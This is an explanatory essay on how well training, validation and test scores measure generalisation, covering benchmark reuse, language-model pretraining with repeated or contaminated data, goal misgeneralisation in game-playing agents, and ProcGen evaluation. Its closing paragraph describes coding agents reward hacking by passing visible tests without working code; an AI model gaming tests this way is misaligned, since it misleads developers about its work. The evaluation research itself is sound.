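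A simpler calculation suggests a larger effect. If models with 75.6% accuracy agree on 85% of images, their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.59. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good models would inflate its score by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if their mistakes were uncorrelated. Similarity between the models reduces the inflation, but the inflation would be small even without it because the validation set is large.

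**Many classes.** The attack with random guesses works best when there are only two possible labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed to inflate the score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They also attacked ImageNet, using a good classifier to limit the guesses for each image to the two most likely classes. Their best attack gained about 3 points in 5,000 submissions. With the same number of submissions, the attack by Blum and Hardt would gain about 7 points on 50,000 random binary labels.

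This can't be the whole explanation, because the Kaggle competitions with two classes also showed little overfitting. One of them, on telling dogs from cats, had 3,750 public test images and 1,225 submissions, and it is not among the five outliers.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) counts the models that a researcher could have described in as many bits as the final one. At most 2ᵇ models can be described in b bits, and a union bound over all of them holds however the researcher found the model. Listing a network's parameters would take millions of bits, but the description only has to explain how to train the network, because another researcher can repeat the training with different random initial parameters and get about the same accuracy.

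The length of the description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything published before the test set existed and nothing published since. The referee understands "momentum 0.9" because momentum is an old technique. The description has to explain batch normalisation in full, since researchers may have adopted it because it did well on this test set.

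The table shows the result for two ImageNet networks. The error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. The short count assumes that the referee knows AlexNet, a 2012 network developed on an earlier version of the data. The long count drops that assumption and uses more bits per word.

| Network | Test error | Short count | Upper limit on true error | Long count | Upper limit on true error |
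|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% | 980 bits | 10.35% |

These limits hold with 95% confidence and are far below the worst-case figures. But they allow the true error to be about twice the test error, so they don't show that there was almost no overfitting. The bit count also depends on judgement, since the same network can take 426 or 1,032 bits. Still, this explanation covers any kind of adaptive search, and it gives a practical warning sign. A model has more room to overfit if it has many odd settings that make sense only because they raised the score.

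### Experiments on tuning

Most reuse in practice is hyperparameter tuning, the search for the best training settings. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish two harms. The chosen model's validation score may be too optimistic, which matters when it is reported as an estimate. Tuning may also replace a model with one that does worse on new data, which they call overtuning.

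Suppose a researcher tries three settings in order, with validation errors of 10%, 9% and 8.5% and test errors of 11%, 10% and 10.5%. Each setting beats the previous one on the validation set, so the researcher selects the third. Its validation error is 2 points below its test error, but the overtuning is only 0.5 points, the difference between its test error and the best test error of the earlier choices. Relative overtuning divides the overtuning by the largest improvement in test error over the first setting, here 1 point, which gives 0.5. A value above 1 means that the final model has a higher test error than the first.

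Schneider and colleagues computed relative overtuning for tuning runs from seven published collections. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had a value below 0.1, and about 10% had a value above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. The results varied a lot between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% ended up worse than they began.

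None of these runs used the test set for tuning. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured what happens when researchers tune on the test set. They point out that this is common. The standard PyTorch training example for ImageNet keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the same images most papers use to report results, and the developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa selected models on the data they used for some of their published results.

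They used five benchmarks with eight models each. For every model they did 30 runs, each with a new random division of the data into training, validation and test sets. In each run they trained the model with 30 randomly chosen settings, for 36,000 trained models in all. They then compared the test accuracy of the setting with the best validation accuracy to that of the setting with the best test accuracy. Three of the benchmarks are language tasks, which test whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). MNIST-1D is a small artificial variant of MNIST.

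| Benchmark | Examples in total | Gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Models that overtake a rival if only they tune on the test set | The same if all models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
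| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 5 of 8 | 0 |

The average gain from tuning on the test set instead of validation data was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. When all models were tuned on the test set, the ranking was the same as with validation tuning except for two pairs of neighbours with almost equal accuracies, and the best model stayed the best on all five benchmarks. On CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set, settings chosen on the original test set did no better than those chosen on validation data, so the gain applied only to the images used for tuning.

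Comparing the gain with run-to-run variation makes it look less harmful than it is. Noise averages out over more runs, but the gain is never negative, so averaging does not remove it. The variation between runs also includes the effect of drawing a new test set each time, whereas models on a real leaderboard share one test set, so the differences between them are less noisy. Fregonara and colleagues stress that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data. Such a comparison let 18 of the 40 models overtake a rival. They also cite a model deliberately tuned on the test data that reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

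The experiment's largest limitation is that it used only random search. The researchers chose the 30 settings without looking at any scores, and used the test scores once, to pick one of the 30 models. This is much closer to choosing from a list fixed in advance than to the attack that uses scores to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ votes. Fregonara and colleagues say that methods which use earlier results to choose the next setting, including manual tuning, could overfit more. Schneider and colleagues describe some evidence for this, a 2025 comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results in this way, overfitted the validation data more than random search did, although its final models were slightly better.

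The experiment also covered only image and text classification, with fairly small models. The CIFAR-10 models differed so much in accuracy that tuning could hardly have changed their order, so the evidence on rankings comes mainly from the other four benchmarks.

### Rankings and scores

The worst-case theory is compatible with the mild overfitting seen in practice. An attacker who submits random guesses and sees 1,000 scores can gain 7 points on 10,000 binary labels. In practice, people mostly trained similar models, tried a limited number of settings and kept the best, which usually inflates scores by less than a point on a test set of 10,000 examples or more. This record doesn't show that reuse is safe for a small test set, or for one that an automated search queries many thousands of times.

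Hardt, who helped develop both the theory and the evidence, concludes that model rankings, rather than scores, are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. The rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit this view. Hardt also describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but was designed to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When researchers trained the main ImageNet architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

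This defence of benchmarks doesn't extend to the measured gap, which depends on each model's actual score. If reuse makes every model on a leaderboard look one point better, the ranking is still correct, but every gap calculated from the leaderboard is one point too small. A researcher who needs to measure the gap still needs an untouched test set.

Hardt also thinks that rankings are less reliable for language models, partly because some models may have seen similar questions in training. Many language model benchmarks also combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

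## Language model training runs: one pass, repeated data and contamination

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The loss is the cross-entropy per token, measured in nats (natural-log units). If the collection is large enough, the model goes through it only once, and the logged training loss stays very close to the held-out loss, even for models with billions of parameters.

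This happens because of the order of operations. At each step the software draws a batch of text, computes the loss of the current weights on it, and only then changes the weights. Write w for the weights before the change and B for the batch. If the text is in random order and nothing repeats, B had no influence on w, so the proof that held-out loss is unbiased applies:

E[ loss of w on B ] = R(w)

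When a model sees each example only once, the training loss logged at each step is a held-out loss for the weights at that step. This setting is the "ideal world" of the Deep Bootstrap experiments. Subtracting the training loss from the validation loss then compares two estimates of the same quantity, as Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* They contrast this with a ResNet-50 that made 200 passes over CIFAR-10 and ended with a training loss below 0.0003 and a test loss of about 0.25. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training with small batches gave the highest training loss but the lowest test loss. This reversal cannot happen with fresh text, because anything that lowers the expected loss on the next batch also lowers the held-out loss.

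The two estimates can still differ. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Portuguese model with a billion parameters, reports a final training loss of 2.48 and a final validation loss of 2.07, with the validation loss lower throughout. Batch noise would push the difference both ways, so a steady gap of about −0.4 needs another cause. The held-out text may have been easier than the training text, or the logged training loss may have included a penalty that the validation loss lacked.

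A near-zero gap does not show that a language model is good, just as it did not for the untrained image classifier. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained models on artificial text from a random process whose entropy they could calculate, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach on new text. In one case this was 5.019 nats. A model trained on plenty of such text reached a validation loss of 5.085, which then rose by at most 0.004. The gap between validation and training loss would not reveal the remaining 0.066 nats.

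A model can also memorise some of its training data while the gap stays near zero. If it knew one training sequence in 10,000 by heart and had a loss of 3 nats on the rest, the average training loss would be only 0.0003 nats lower. That difference would be too small to detect from the gap, but the memorised sequences could contain someone's private data.

### Text the model has already trained on

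As with image classifiers, researchers have to measure the finished model's loss on its training text separately. Lesci, Meister and colleagues did this in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints. They followed 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through the first pass over the data.

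The simplest estimate of memorisation is the measured gap for one batch, the held-out loss minus the loss on that batch. It is unreliable if the batch happens to be harder than the held-out text, or if the developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. Lesci and colleagues therefore subtract the gap that existed just before the model trained on the batch:

memorisation = (held-out loss − batch loss) now − (held-out loss − batch loss) before

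Suppose that just before the model trained on a batch, the loss was 2.60 on that batch and 2.50 on held-out data, and that both losses are later 2.35. The gap between held-out and batch loss has risen from −0.10 to zero, so training on the batch lowered its loss by an extra 0.10. The method assumes that the two losses would otherwise have fallen by the same amount.

Memorisation was strongest just after the model trained on a batch, and it was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the pass, much of the early memorisation had faded, and the last batches were the most strongly memorised. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this is because the learning rate falls during training, so later updates overwrite less.

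Anyone remeasuring the training loss on a sample of the training text should therefore draw that sample from the whole run. The last few thousand batches are easiest to find, but using only those would make the gap look larger than it is for most of the data.

### When the text repeats

From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on each batch, so the logged loss becomes an ordinary training loss and a gap can develop between it and the validation loss. The training loss keeps falling, while the validation loss usually reaches a minimum and then rises.

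Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for that size. Its validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 of 100, at 4.015, and rose for the rest of the run. Shin and Kim trained two models for 32 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web pages. The validation loss of the model with 336 million parameters was lowest after 4.7 epochs, at 4.89, and ended at 7.61. This rise of 2.7 nats means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about 15. The loss of the model with 134 million parameters rose from 4.97 to 7.80. Shin and Kim used only one seed for each model, but the effect is far larger than any plausible variation between seeds.

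The epoch at which the minimum occurs depends on the model and the data. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports a minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs for a model of fixed size trained on 10 to 100 million tokens, and earlier for larger models.

The lowest validation loss also depends on the training recipe. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay and a tuned number of epochs, the validation loss was 3.88. Much stronger weight decay, tuned together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, reduced it to 3.42. Chen and colleagues got a lower minimum by varying the prediction task, such as training on some sequences in reverse, and Yang and colleagues by averaging the outputs of independently trained models.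 Lowering the learning rate during training helped little in Shin and Kim's runs, removing only 7 to 12% of the rise in validation loss. So even when validation loss reaches its minimum early, a model trained with another recipe may still learn more from the same text.

#### What the gap measures after many epochs

The artificial text shows what a large gap consists of. In one of Shin and Kim's settings, the model trained on 2 million tokens for about 65 epochs. These are its losses with and without random-token replacement, which swaps 15% of the input tokens for random ones during training:

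| | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss on new text | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Loss on training text | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Loss on held-out text | 10.02 | 7.32 |
| Measured gap | 9.72 | 7.02 |
| Training passages reproduced word for word | 55% | 79% |

A training loss of 0.30 is far below the lowest possible loss on new text, so the model must have memorised its training text. Having too little text accounts for only about 4.94 nats of the 9.72-nat gap, because an otherwise identical model with 70 times as much text had a held-out loss of 5.085. The other 4.78 nats, the difference between the larger-data model's loss and 0.30, reflect how well the smaller-data model memorised random choices that no model could predict in new text. The gap therefore overstates the effect of limited data, as it does for image classifiers that fit their training sets perfectly.

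Replacement shrank the gap by 2.7 nats, yet the model could reproduce more of its training text. The gap measures how much worse the model does on new text than on training text, and this result shows that it can fall while memorisation rises.

### What a repeated token is worth

Developers who are short of text need to know how many epochs are worth the computation. The usual starting point is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), which found that at a fixed compute budget, up to about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, with rapidly falling returns after that. Their scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run, counts each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one. In simplified form, for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, of which U are unique,

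loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η(D − U))^β

Here η is the value of a repeated token, between 0 and 1, E is the loss that no amount of data or parameters removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. The bracket is never smaller than U, so the predicted loss with repetition is never higher than the loss after one pass over the same text, and the formula cannot describe the rising part of a U-shaped loss curve.

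Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured η directly. Suppose four epochs over a billion tokens give the same held-out loss as one pass over 3.1 billion fresh tokens. The three billion repeated tokens were then worth 2.1 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.7. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each with runs of the same size on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

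2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is about five for 20 tokens per parameter and ten for 300. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, the extra epochs had made the loss worse.

They also measured the cost of repetition, meaning the held-out loss minus that of an equally long run on fresh text. In bits per byte of text, it was close to

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

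For 300 million parameters and five epochs over 500 million tokens, z is 2.4 and the penalty is about 0.05 bits per byte. This formula explains why earlier studies disagreed about model size. On a fixed collection of text, z grows with the model, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to 4 for two billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, z and the best number of epochs hardly change.

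Xu and colleagues found another problem with the older laws. Chinchilla, a widely used law from 2022, adds one term for model size and another for data, so it predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In their runs, the larger models gained more. Their law, SoftQ, puts both quantities inside one term:

loss = E + ( A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)) )^(α/ρ)

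When the laws were fitted to runs on 100 to 300 million tokens and used to predict the losses at 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ, 0.031 for Chinchilla and 0.033 for a law of Muennighoff's type. SoftQ also fitted an independent set of runs best. However, it predicts the lowest loss a well-tuned recipe can reach, so it doesn't describe the rise in loss when training goes on too long.

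Some scaling laws use "loss" to mean something other than the loss on held-out text. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effect of mixing and repeating text of different quality, with an average error of 0.15%. Its loss is calculated from scores on five benchmarks, so subtracting a training loss from it would not give a generalisation gap.

### Collections that repeat only in part

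Most developers try to remove duplicates, but some always remain. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, tested how much harm they do. Repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens in every run, and the runs differed only in how many distinct documents were repeated. One run might repeat a large set of documents ten times and another a tiny set a thousand times. No run trained on the held-out documents.

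The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, it peaked at about 155 repeats of a set of 4.5 million tokens. Across the experiments, the highest held-out loss was 1.0 to 4.2% above that of a run without repetition. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so for the largest model the worst case was no better than a run without repetition that used 67% of the computation. The 67% relies on a curve fitted to only six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues regard the peak itself as the firmer result. They found a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, which suggests that the peak isn't specific to language models.

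The gap would be a misleading measure of the harm from repeated data. The largest model had a held-out loss of about 3.0 nats. If it had fully memorised the repeated tenth of its training data, its average training loss would be about 2.7 nats, a gap of 0.3. But repetition raised the held-out loss by at most 4.2%, or about 0.12 nats.

The order in which text is repeated also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with repeating the whole collection the same number of times.

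### Validation loss and benchmark scores

Held-out loss is not always a good guide to what a model can do, which is what people usually care about. In November 2025, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reported that a one-billion-parameter model, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens, kept improving on multiple-choice benchmarks after its validation loss had reached a minimum and started to rise. In some runs, the scores improved until the end of training.

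The paper's explanation is that validation loss depends on the probability of the correct text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether the right answer is more probable than the wrong ones. Suppose the loss on the right answer rises from 40 to 45 nats, and the loss on the best wrong answer rises from 41 to 50. The loss on the right answer is worse, but the model picks it by a wider margin. In the paper's measurements, the losses on right and wrong answers both rose after the minimum, and the difference between them kept growing. The paper suggests that repetition makes the model overconfident about some passages, which inflates the loss in the same way as in image classifiers.

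Repetition does eventually lower the scores, as it did in a run that repeated 0.5 billion tokens 192 times, though they fell much later than the validation loss started rising. Among standard left-to-right models trained on a billion tokens, larger ones with up to eight billion parameters also scored worse than the one-billion-parameter model. The finding therefore supports training somewhat past the validation loss minimum, but not indefinitely.

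Ordinary pretraining gives different results. Fazla and colleagues trained models of three sizes for one pass through their text, with three ways of setting the batch size and three seeds each. They tested the models on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on CommonsenseQA, which consists of everyday knowledge questions.

| Parameters | Batch size | Validation loss | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
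|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Large | 3.514 | 27.97% | 27.27% |
| 100 million | Small | 3.461 | 28.98% | 29.03% |
| 100 million | Adaptive | 3.435 | 29.15% | 29.07% |
| 600 million | Small | 2.919 | 40.43% | 32.43% |
| 600 million | Large | 2.871 | 43.05% | 32.92% |
| 600 million | Adaptive | 2.848 | 43.11% | 33.33% |
| 1 billion | Small | 2.685 | 50.90% | 33.66% |
| 1 billion | Large | 2.670 | 51.12% | 34.89% |
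| 1 billion | Adaptive | 2.633 | 51.86% | 36.53% |

At every size, a lower validation loss went with a higher score on both benchmarks, although some differences between neighbouring rows are smaller than the variation between seeds.

Xu and colleagues offer weaker support from repeated text. An extra training loss on partly masked input lowered the validation loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317, and six of eight benchmark measures improved. The biggest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would get 50%, so this is hardly a gain in ability. Most of the other differences are no larger than about one standard error.

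The evidence is consistent if the usefulness of validation loss depends on the stage of training. Until validation loss reaches its minimum, it falls as models get better at tasks, so it ranks them well. After that, growing overconfidence can raise the loss and hide further improvement. A developer who repeats text many times should therefore choose the checkpoint by scores on a separate set of validation tasks, and report the validation loss as well.

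### Copies of held-out text in the training data

All these measurements assume that the held-out text is new to the model. If a fraction q of it has copies in the training data that the model has memorised, the measured held-out loss is an average of two very different losses. Write R for the loss on new text and r for the loss on the memorised copies:

measured gap = true gap − q × (R − r)

Suppose R is 3.0 and the training loss is 2.8, so the true gap is 0.2. In Shin and Kim's experiments the loss on memorised text was between 0.04 and 0.83 nats, so take r = 0.3. If 5% of the held-out text is memorised, the held-out loss is

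0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 2.865

and the gap falls to 0.065, a third of its true value. At 7.4% it disappears. In a single-pass run, where the gap between logged and held-out loss should be about zero, 5% would make it −0.135. A negative gap is therefore a reason to look for copies, but overlap is not always the likeliest cause. To explain the whole gap in *Manacá-1B*, almost a fifth of the validation text would have to be memorised.

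Web text contains so many duplicates that held-out documents can easily have near-copies in the training data. Liu and colleagues collected 15 trillion English tokens from repeated crawls of the web, and 3.7 trillion remained after they removed near-duplicates. The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models, shrank from about 300 to 207 billion tokens. Each removed document has a near-copy among those that remain. In a random held-out sample taken before deduplication, at least three quarters of the text from the crawls, or nearly a third from the Pile, would therefore have had a near-copy elsewhere in the collection.

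A copy of held-out text in the training data doesn't always bring the loss on that text close to zero. The Pythia results suggest that a model often loses most of the advantage from text it was trained on only once, early in the run. Repeating the data makes leaks much worse, because the model trains on each leaked document again in every epoch. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, whose longest benchmarked run repeated a billion tokens 480 times, warns that heavy reuse calls for stricter checks.

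Exact copies of test passages are the easiest to remove from the training text, and Chai and Xiong deleted them. Chudnovsky and colleagues note that near-copies, reworded templates and paraphrased pages can survive even careful filtering. Another check is to give the model the start of a held-out passage and see whether it continues the passage word for word. In Shin and Kim's experiments, models trained without replacement did this for 40 to 69% of the 50-token passages from the training text and for none from the held-out text. A rate above zero on long held-out passages would suggest that the training text contains copies of them, but a model can also learn from a copy without being able to recite it.

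#### Benchmarks

For a benchmark, the same calculation uses accuracy. If a model would get a share a of new questions right, and has memorised the answers to a fraction q of the published ones, its score is

a + q × (1 − a)

When a share q = 10% of the test items has been memorised, a model that would score 40% without contamination scores 46%, and one that would score 90% scores 91%. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most and makes the differences between models look smaller, provided all of them have memorised the same share.

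Cheng and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems with new numbers, and their results allow a rough estimate of q. On AIME 2024, the average score fell by 14.2 points to 70.3%. If memorised answers caused the whole drop, q would be 14.2/29.7, or about 48%. For AIME 2025 it would be about 25%, and for GSM8K about zero. The AIME figures are probably too high, since some of the new versions may have been harder. New numbers leave the method of solution unchanged, so this test cannot detect whether a model has learned the method from a published solution. Detecting that requires questions written from scratch after the model's training data was collected.

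## Agents, hidden tests and use outside the test distribution

A held-out set tests a model only on the kinds of example it contains, even if none of those examples appear in the training data. Suppose two models give the same answers to every input that the training distribution can produce, but different answers to other inputs. They have the same training loss and the same held-out loss on every sample from that distribution, so their measured gaps are also the same. Collecting more held-out examples from that distribution does not help distinguish them, because the models agree on all of those examples.

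Rare inputs cause almost the same problem. If two models differ on one input in 100,000, a held-out set of 10,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing none of those inputs. The models' population error rates differ by at most 0.001 percentage points. But if a fifth of the inputs in deployment are of this kind, the error rates there can differ by up to 20 percentage points.

### Equal held-out scores, different behaviour

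In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in ordinary trained models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. Held-out scores don't distinguish these models, so which one the researcher gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

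They contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure, in which the best possible model for the training distribution relies on a misleading clue. In some photographs of skin lesions, for example, doctors have drawn ink marks around the lesions they suspect. A classifier that uses the ink will do better on held-out photographs from the same source, since the doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show. But the ink will be missing when the classifier has to make the judgement itself. Any model that does as well as possible on these photographs will rely on the ink. In the underspecified case, a model without such a defect would score just as well, but nothing in the procedure ensures that training finds it.

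D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by retraining the same model with an arbitrary choice changed, usually the random seed. They checked that held-out performance stayed the same, then ran stress tests. One type compares performance between groups, such as people with different skin types. Another shifts the distribution, for instance by adding noise to the images or changing the instrument that records them. A third changes a single input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes.

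D'Amour and colleagues looked for a spread between the retrained models' stress-test results. If all the models get worse by the same amount, the stress test may simply be harder, as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set was. If some get much worse than others, the models differ in an important way that the held-out score does not measure. The team found such spreads in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

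Error rates on a stress test will vary somewhat between seeds by chance. With 2,000 examples, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so differences of about a point mean little. Researchers can use larger differences to choose between models, and D'Amour and colleagues found that requiring better stress-test behaviour need not lower held-out performance.

### The agents that ignored the coin

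The problem can be worse for agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving one answer. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for some outcomes and adjusts it to increase its return, the total reward it collects. Agents with different goals can earn the same return in training.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train on some and test on others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

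In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the training levels, the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour, and the second is probably easier to learn. An agent with either goal would get the same return on held-out levels with the coin in its usual place, and the same gap between training and held-out return, so neither measurement can be used to tell which goal the agent learned.

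In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was in a random place. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than partial learning of the right goal. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and their agents got the coin only somewhat more often than that.

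Other games gave similar results. An agent trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

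More varied training levels help, but the amount of variety needed depends on the game. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. In the maze, agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

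A small share of varied levels can change what an agent learns while barely affecting its held-out score. Suppose 2% of both the training and held-out levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that ignores coins still reaches the coin by accident in 59% of those levels. Its wrong goal then makes it miss the coin in 41% of 2%, or about 0.8%, of all levels. On 1,000 held-out levels that is about eight failures, which would be hard to notice among the ordinary failures from enemies and obstacles. Testing the agent only on the levels with randomly placed coins would make the problem obvious.

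### Gaps in return and the random floor

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually report the gap as return on training levels minus return on held-out levels. This reverses the order used for losses because a higher return is better. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that this gap needs the random floor as a reference point, meaning the return from choosing actions at random on the same levels.

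Keshari trained agents on eight games from ProcGen, the suite that includes CoinRun, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels per game. Each game had six runs of 8 million steps. A trained agent assigns a probability to each of 15 actions. At test time, it can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action, and the choice can change the result greatly. The table shows average returns on held-out levels for five of the games, and the gaps under each rule.

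| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Likeliest action | Gap, sampled | Gap, likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |

In Miner, an agent with the same weights scores five times as much as random play when it samples its actions, and about half as much as random play when it always takes the most likely one. Always taking the most likely action gives the smaller gap, so choosing between the two rules by gap would select the one that does worse than random play. Ranking image classifiers by gap similarly put the untrained network first.

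In CoinRun, the agent gets the coin in only about 57% of held-out levels, compared with 33% for random play. It does about equally badly on the training levels, so the gap is only 0.02, which could be mistaken for almost perfect generalisation.

Taking the most likely action can be worse than random, and a likely reason is that the agent gets stuck. If it gives "left" a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49 at a dead end where only "right" leads out, it soon escapes by sampling but never escapes by always taking the most likely action. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate it. A competing explanation was that the agent splits its probability between several buttons that do the same thing, so that a worse button comes out on top. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing did not raise the scores, which counts against that explanation. In Fruitbot, though,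 taking the most likely action did better.

In Heist, the agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. With sampled actions, it completed about 29% of the held-out levels, compared with 32% for random play, so there is no sign that it learned anything useful for new levels. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps. Their return on training levels was 6.94, compared with 4.42 for the shorter runs, but their held-out return was 3.00, still no better than random play. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 because the return on training levels rose. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

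In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.39 even though it had learned nothing. The training levels may be slightly easier, or the difference may be chance. Measuring random play on both sets shows how much of an agent's gap could have the same cause.

Keshari also checked the released code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven evaluated agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of agents trained to output probabilities. The evaluation code in nine of them did not make this choice explicitly. Six reported a running average over episodes played while training continued, which mixes several versions of the agent in the same way as the running loss in Keras. Keshari does not claim that any published figure is wrong. Each project used the same procedure for its training and held-out figures, so the two can be compared,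 but a reader may not know which agent they describe.

The choice of held-out levels matters too. On Heist, Keshari compared the held-out returns of two network designs on three random draws of levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. So whether the same trained agents looked significantly different depended on which levels were drawn.

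The study covers eight of ProcGen's sixteen games and one training algorithm, and most of its agents were trained for less than the standard amount. Well-trained agents often put more probability on a single action, so the choice of rule probably matters less for them. Random play is also a weak baseline, and an agent trained without seeing the screen would be a stronger one.

### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

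Developers often give a coding agent a set of tests and let it edit the program until the tests pass. The tests then work like training examples, and the pass rate like a training score. An agent can raise the pass rate without writing a program that works, which is a form of reward hacking. Tests that the agent never sees can expose this.

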